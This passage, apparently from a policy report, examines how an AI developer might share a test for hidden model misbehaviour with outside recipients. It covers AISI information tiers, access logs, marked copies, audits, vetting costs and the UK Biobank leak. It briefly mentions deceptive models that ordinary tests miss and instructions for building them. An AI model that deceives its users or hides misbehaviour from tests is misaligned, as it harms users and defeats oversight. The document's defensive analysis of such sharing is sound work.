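A's incentives also differ from the public's. The benefits in the table go mostly to users of other companies' models, while A bears the loss of its trade secrets and any embarrassment. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* asked what protects an organisation from legal or reputational consequences if it discloses a risk before anyone has a remedy. They warned that without such protection, organisations may have strong reasons to suppress what they know. A company that applied the rule counting only its own benefits and losses would probably share too little.

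### Three tiers for AI safety institutes

Estimating benefits and risks for every recipient takes time, so an organisation that shares often may prefer to sort its information in advance. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way for government AI safety institutes to do this. In 2024 the British and American institutes joined an international network whose members agreed to share research and test results "as appropriate". Both countries have leading AI developers, so their institutes tend to learn things that other members cannot.

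The proposal starts with information that would be useful to share, because it would build trust, agreement or expertise. The institute then answers two questions:

1. Is the information sensitive or proprietary?
2. If it leaked, could it advance research into AI capabilities or increase risks to national security?

If both answers are no, the institute shares the information with the whole network by default. If either is clearly yes, it withholds the information from the network for now but may still share it with particular allies. It decides the remaining cases individually.

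| Tier | Thurnherr's examples | Default |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Standards for testing models and managing risk; testing software; definitions of an AI incident | Share with the network |
| "Gray area" | Early safety research; detailed testing methods; capability forecasts; test results shared after a model's release | Decide case by case |
| "High trust" | Test results shared before release; access to unreleased models; cyber incidents at AI companies; model weights and other trade secrets | Withhold from the network; perhaps share with one ally |

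A's new test is a detailed testing method, so it would fall into the gray area. The data and settings would be high-trust information. A could probably share with everyone the general lesson that ordinary tests miss some hidden misbehaviour, after removing anything that revealed how it trains its models.

This is a sensible default and fits the decision rule fairly well. Definitions of an incident would do so little harm in the wrong hands that checking recipients would waste effort. Certificates are most useful in the gray area, where the decision to share often depends on who is asking.

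But the tiers classify information, while need also depends on the recipient. An institute about to test a model with A's fault may have a much stronger claim to the data and settings than another institute has to a gray-area forecast. Thurnherr's exception for particular allies allows for this, but the proposal includes no method for choosing them. She also acknowledges that the categories are broad and that some test results are much more sensitive than others.

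The workshop participants suggested adjusting the level of detail to the recipient's security clearance or legal mandate, so that different organisations would receive different threat models. A legal mandate is reasonable evidence that an institute has work to do on a subject, but it does not show that the institute needs a particular finding now, or that the person opening the file is working on the problem.

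Thurnherr identifies some drawbacks of sharing that would arise even if nothing leaked. Developers might stop confiding in an institute that passed on too much, especially where no law compels them to cooperate. Sharing also discourages useful duplication. If every institute adopted A's test, for example, they would all miss whatever it misses, whereas working separately they might have devised several different tests. A could reduce this problem by sharing the warning early and asking some of the others to try devising their own tests before they see A's.

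### What can A check afterwards?

Once Halvorsen has the test, A can no longer prevent every misuse, but it may be able to detect some.

| Control | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Which account opened the file, when, and how much it copied | Who was at the keyboard; photographs; conversations |
| Marked copies | Whose copy leaked, if enough of it turns up | A rewritten or remembered version |
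| Audits of permitted use | Extra readers, missing test results, files that B should have deleted | Work that B kept out of its records |
| Penalties | Nothing by themselves | Anyone who does not expect to get caught |

Logs are more useful if someone reads them promptly. UK Biobank learned of its leak through an email from an anonymous researcher. It later obtained backup logs going back to mid-2024, but warned that they might be incomplete. A should use software to flag unusual activity, such as Halvorsen's account copying the whole file at 3 a.m., and have someone ask her about it the next day.

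UK Biobank also did not screen what researchers downloaded. Since 2024 most researchers had been able to analyse the data only on its online platform, where they could download their results but were not supposed to download individual volunteers' records. UK Biobank now plans to check every outgoing file, by hand at first. A could check outgoing files too if it kept the test on its own server and let Halvorsen download only her results, but B would then have to give that server access to its unreleased models.

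If A finds ten places in a document where either of two wordings would work, it can make 1,024 differently marked copies. But two recipients who compare their copies can find and remove many of the differences.

For a large dataset, A can instead give each recipient a different selection of items. *AuditShare* (2019) tested a system that identifies a leaker by comparing the leaked items with what each recipient received. In simulations with 20,000 items and six recipients, it reliably identified a single leaker once 6% of that recipient's items had leaked. When several recipients worked together, the threshold was 10%, and accuracy fell as more of them joined in. If Halvorsen had 5,000 of A's training examples, a leaker would have to release about 300 before A could reliably tell whose copy it was, but someone could do a lot of harm with just the 20 most useful examples.

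The system could also detect a sender that leaked its own data, once 9% of it had leaked. This matters to B, which would not want A to leak a finding and blame Halvorsen.

Even a successful trace usually identifies a copy rather than a person. UK Biobank matched the data from the original listing to an approved project by comparing it with internal records, but had to ask the hospital who had exported the data.

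Audits can catch some misuse that never becomes public. An auditor could ask B for the results of Halvorsen's test, compare the list of readers with the access logs, and confirm that B had deleted the file when her task ended. A needs to use its right to audit as well as write it into the contract. UK Biobank's contracts allowed it to audit researchers and required them to delete downloaded data when their projects ended. In 2026 its committee still had to recommend a programme to confirm those deletions and audit the results.

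Penalties can include damages, exclusion from future sharing and, for stolen trade secrets, prosecution. *AI Security Priorities* cites a former Google engineer convicted in a US court of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. But severe penalties can discourage honest people from reporting mistakes. If Halvorsen loses a laptop, A wants to hear about it that evening. A should therefore promise more lenient treatment to anyone who reports a leak promptly. It should also give B's other staff a safe way to report one, since people may want the kind of protection sought by the source of the UK Biobank tip-off, who asked to remain anonymous.

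### Why misuse inside B's research is hardest to see

The controls work best when a file leaves B or reaches someone who should not have it. B could use A's settings to train a better commercial model without either happening. Halvorsen has permission to open the file, and she can describe a useful trick to a colleague from memory. Her logs would look the same whether she was repairing a fault, learning how A trains its models, or both.

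The resulting model would also give A little evidence. Developers hire from one another, read the same papers and often arrive at similar methods. Suppose A initially thinks there is a 2% chance that B has misused its settings, and B then releases a model that A can tell was trained in a similar way. If B was certain to release such a model after misusing the settings, and had a 50% chance of releasing one without misusing them, A should raise its estimate only to about 4%. That may justify a question to B's lawyers, but it would be very weak evidence in court.

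Some misuse leaves even less evidence. If A's data show that an approach fails, B can save months by not trying it, which leaves no experiment record for an auditor to find.

An auditor who already has access to B's research, such as an independent verification organisation, could look for changes to B's training soon after Halvorsen opened the file and interview the people who made them. This would catch crude copying, but a careful team could give a plausible independent reason for almost any change. A should therefore remove commercially valuable details before sharing and assume that B will learn from whatever remains.

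### The cost of refusing the wrong people

In the earlier example, vetting refused eight people who would have leaked and about 50 who would not, or about six honest people for each leaker. Leaving aside its expense and delay, vetting therefore does more good than harm if the harm from one leaker's disclosure is more than about six times the benefit an honest recipient would provide. Instructions for making a deceptive model easily meet that condition, but a routine jailbreak that several companies urgently need to block may not.

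Vetting is likely to refuse honest people from some groups more often than from others. A small developer may have no recent audit, and a foreign engineer's records may be in a country where A's screening company cannot check them. Suppose vetting passes only 60% of honest applicants from such a group, though its members are no more likely to leak than anyone else. It then refuses honest applicants from the group at eight times the usual rate, and applicants from the group who pass have a 0.34% chance of leaking instead of the usual 0.21%. That difference comes entirely from the quality of the vetting, but a sender might take it as a reason to distrust the group.

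It may be worth sharing the test with an engineer at a small developer even if nobody can vet her. Suppose her company has fewer users than B, so giving her the test is worth $2 million instead of $15 million. If the chance of a leak is 1% and a leak would do $20 million of harm, the expected harm is $200,000, so A should send her the test once it has confirmed who she is and what she is working on. A should reconsider if people learn that it has dropped its vetting and dishonest people start to apply, because a 10% chance of a leak would raise the expected harm to $2 million and cancel the benefit.

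Small companies may also need the most help. David Lindner, the security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed about the Mythos incident, thought AI-assisted attacks could disproportionately affect smaller companies that cannot keep up. *AI Security Priorities* notes that when one organisation discovers a failure, others often don't learn of it until it happens again. If A refuses to share a finding with a small developer whose model later deceives its users, A's decision will have contributed to the harm, although nobody may ever connect the two.

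The case for excluding foreign recipients is stronger when their government can compel them to disclose a finding. Insurance Journal's *UK Health Data Listed for Sale on China’s Alibaba After Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the British security agency MI5 had raised concerns about Chinese researchers' access to UK Biobank. The British government approved the access anyway, and all three listings offering the data for sale were later traced to projects at Chinese institutions.

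A ban on Chinese institutions would have prevented those listings. It would also have excluded many honest researchers, possibly including the one who reported the sale, whom UK Biobank presumes to be based in China. In the two cases that UK Biobank could explain, the immediate problem was that someone used another person's account, which can happen in any country. UK Biobank then suspended its platform for every researcher until it could check what they took out. That protected the volunteers' data but stopped a great deal of legitimate medical research, some of it mid-analysis.

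A usually has options between full access and refusal. It can send the warning to any developer whose systems might have the fault, show more sensitive material under supervision, and let a refused applicant offer other evidence, such as a reference from a researcher A already trusts. It should also tell the applicant which requirement she failed. An engineer who knows she needs a newer audit can get one, but if A says only that she is "not eligible", she won't know whether to try again or look for the fault herself.
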